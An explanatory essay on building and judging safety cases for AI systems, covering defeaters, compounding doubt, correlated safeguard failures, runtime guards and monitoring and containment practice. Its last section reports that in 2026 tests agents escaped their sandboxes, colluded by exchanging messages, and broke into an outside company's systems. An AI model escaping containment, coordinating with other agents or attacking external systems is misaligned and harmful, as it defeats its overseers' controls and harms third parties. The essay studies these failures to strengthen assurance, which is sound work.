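In Assurance 2.0, a *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt part of the case, such as a suspicion that the new provider corrupts archives larger than a terabyte. The company can refute a defeater with evidence, change the system so that the defeater no longer applies, or record it as a remaining doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend explicitly asking outside reviewers to find defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

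One safety case uses this method to support the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on two smaller claims: that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even with its safeguards removed, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an *inability* argument because it depends on the system being unable to do the harm. A *control* argument depends on safeguards to prevent harm that the system could do, and a *trustworthiness* argument depends on the system not doing the harm even though it could.

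An inability argument no longer holds once the system is capable enough to cause the harm in question. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached it. A safety case for Astra therefore needs a control or trustworthiness argument for cyber harm. Evaluation awareness weakens tests of trustworthiness more than it weakens other tests.

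### How doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of their case that depended on all seven of its components holding. They calculated how confident a reviewer must be in each component to be 95% confident in the fragment. If the doubts are independent, the confidences multiply, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A more cautious method adds the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%. Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every component. If the reviewer is only 95% confident in each, multiplying gives 70% confidence in the fragment and adding gives 65%. With 100 components, the reviewer would need 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

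Adding the doubts gives a valid upper limit on the total doubt however they are related, just as the chance of any failure cannot exceed the sum of the hazards. Multiplying the confidence levels instead gives a slightly better answer, but the company has to defend the assumption that the doubts are independent.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that reviewers can justify such high figures, especially for judgements about future events. As a partial remedy, they propose a version of the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates, that uses language models in place of the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasons given for each number. But a repeatable estimate may still be wrong, and models that share a flaw would all give the same wrong number.

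The result also applies only to arguments in which every component is essential. If two arguments support the same claim and each independently has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

Confidence in a claim is different from any probability stated in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times in 20. That 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are, whatever they predict. The 95% chance of survival, by contrast, is part of the company's claim about its agent, and the company still has to ask how likely the argument for that claim is to be flawed.

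### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two numbers. Let X be the event that harm occurs and A the event that the argument is sound, meaning here that it has no serious flaw. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A risk of one in a million derived from a safety argument is only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 99% chance of being sound, and the risk is 1% if it is unsound. The total risk is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the stated risk. Nearly all of this comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so the total would still be about 10⁻⁴ if more testing lowered the stated risk to one in a billion.

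A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and only flaws that are both serious and easy to notice lead to retraction. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription. Recent AI safety theory also contains errors. Agarwal's proof about finite queries has a faulty step, and an example in Gumbau Mezquita's paper refutes one of the paper's conclusions.

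Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by looking separately at its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. For the file agent, the background theory is probability theory, which is in little doubt. The model's assumption that the tested backups resemble those in use is much more doubtful. Mistakes in calculation or programming can also stay hidden for years. Programmers took nine years to find a bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries, because it appeared only with very large lists. A backup check with a similar bug would pass every test on archives of ordinary size.

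Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt about an argument might just as well mean the true risk is lower, but only for moderate risks. When the stated risk is one in a million, almost any plausible estimate of the risk if the argument is unsound is higher, so doubt raises the total. They add that a second argument can reduce this doubt, even if some always remains. If it reaches the same conclusion and its flaws are independent of the first one's, the probability that both are unsound in the example is only one in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about two in a million.

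The formula is more useful for deciding what to improve than for producing a final number, because the risk under an unsound argument is largely a guess. Suppose the company keeps another copy of its files where the agent cannot reach it, which lowers the risk in the unsound case from 1% to 0.01%. The total again falls to about two in a million, even though the argument hasn't improved. This works only if whatever is wrong with the argument doesn't also affect the extra copy.

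### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose three safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous deletions. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.01³, or one dangerous deletion in a million. But suppose all three read the same backup log, and for one dangerous deletion in 1,000, a false "complete" entry in that log causes them all to miss it. Then at least one in 1,000 gets through, and adding a fourth safeguard that reads the same log does not lower that minimum.

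Testing each safeguard separately cannot distinguish these two situations, because each safeguard misses 1% of dangerous deletions in both. If the company knows nothing about how the misses are related, it can claim only that at most 1% of these deletions get through, the same as with a single safeguard.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed having several teams write a program from the same specification and letting the majority decide each output. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 random acceptance tests and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed in the million tests, and the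 average failure rate was about 0.07%.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255. Three or more failed together in 704 tests, compared with an expected number of less than one. One program from Virginia failed in 323 tests, and one program from California also failed in every one of those tests.

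About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the computers' limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

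Voting would still have helped. Averaged over all possible groups of three from the 27 programs, at least two fail together in about 37 tests per million, while a single program fails in 702 per million. The group is therefore about 19 times as reliable, but it would have been more than 600 times as reliable if failures were independent. The difference between 127 and 1,255 is far too large to be due to chance. Knight and Leveson do not conclude that the method is useless, and they note that their result comes from one fairly small problem. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

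Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must hardly ever fail. By the rule of three, showing that three safeguards together miss at most one dangerous deletion in a million takes about 3 million dangerous test cases without a joint miss, the same number needed to show that failure rate for a single safeguard.

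At more modest levels, the company can measure the dependence by testing the second safeguard on the cases the first one missed. The chance that both miss is the first one's miss rate multiplied by the second one's miss rate on those cases. If each safeguard misses 1% of all dangerous cases, but the second misses 30% of those the first missed, 0.3% get past both, compared with 0.01% if their misses were independent. A test set of 10,000 dangerous cases would leave about 100 for this second measurement.

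Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that cost used to be a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, and that people have started experimenting now that language models make programs cheap. But if one model writes every version, all of them may contain the same misreading of the specification. The company would face a similar problem if its monitor used the same model as the file agent. A different model might help, but it would still rely on the same log, unlike a test restore.

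### Relying on the system around the model

Conventional assurance aims for a nearly complete understanding of how critical components work. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned components and rely on the surrounding architecture instead. A *guard*, a simpler component that engineers can assure to a high standard, checks the learned component's behavior at runtime. The file agent's wrapper is a guard.

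They also doubt that anyone can validate the assumption that components fail independently, so a safety case cannot simply multiply the guard's failure rate by the model's. Without evidence about how the failures are related, the case can count only the guard's own reliability, which must then be nearly as high as the top-level claim requires. This is realistic for a program that checks for a second copy, but much harder for a guard that must recognise when an agent is misleading the owner of a file.

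Even a perfect guard protects only against hazards that somebody has identified. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. It attributes the failures to the earlier stage of checking that the requirements cover every hazard. Its example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control function MCAS, where nobody had properly dealt with a possible fault in a single sensor. A company that never thought of corrupt backups could make the same kind of mistake, even if its wrapper met its specification exactly.

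In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or layered defences in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on weaker methods such as red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, followed by adjustments to the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they objected that attention was shifting from the safe use of AI to "safe AI" and called for the reverse.

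*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) describes three gaps that assurance can leave open. The semantic gap is the difference between intended and specified behaviour. A responsibility gap arises when nobody meets the usual conditions for moral responsibility for a harm, and a liability gap concerns compensation for the victims. Suppose the safety case counts a staff member's approval as a safeguard, but that person sees only the agent's own summary. The approval then adds little protection, and it would be unfair to blame the staff member for the loss.

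Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous systems and identify extensions to conventional methods. They claim only that combining these extensions may partly close the gap with conventional systems. Their analysis is compatible with using a guard, which reduces how much the company must know about the model, and is a reminder to look for what the guard and its specification leave out.

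### What developers relied on in 2026

The developers of the most capable models now base their safety arguments on a mixture of tests, monitoring and containment. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards at every stage of training. Monitoring and containment are layers around the model, so Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 criticism no longer applies well to OpenAI.

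OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, use of the model revealed defeaters that testing had missed. The new evaluations cover the failures OpenAI saw, but they give much weaker evidence about kinds of failure that have not yet occurred.

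A safety case for testing a dangerous model usually also assumes that the model cannot reach real systems during the test. This assumption proved false at OpenAI in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

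The agents were therefore not isolated from the internet or from each other. Their access to the internet made the test itself harmful. Because one agent's behaviour could influence the rest, the 1,200 agents were not 1,200 independent trials, and applying the rule of three to them or multiplying their separate chances of misbehaving would give a meaningless answer. The incident also fits the formula of Ord and colleagues. However small the risk of a contained test, the chance that containment fails sets a lower limit on the total risk, unless further safeguards still work when it does.

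OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes (the closed environments where it runs its models), network access and permissions. It also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run would wait until it had established "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

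Car and aircraft manufacturers can get guidance on how much evidence is enough from standards such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C, which set the amount of assurance work for a given level of risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves.

Published test results do not fill this gap, because a measured failure rate does not establish how confident a reviewer should be in a safety claim. For example, Astra's low rate of falsifying data in Apollo's test could support one component of a safety case, but a reviewer would also need to know how likely the test is to reflect real use.

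Some premises are easier to check than the model's alignment, and the company should check them for as long as it relies on them. For example, a small program on the test server could try to reach the live servers and the internet every few minutes, and stop all tests if it reached either. It would detect a connection left open by mistake, but not a route that only a skilled attacker would find. To find such a route, the company needs people, or another AI system, to attack the isolation before the agent's tests begin.
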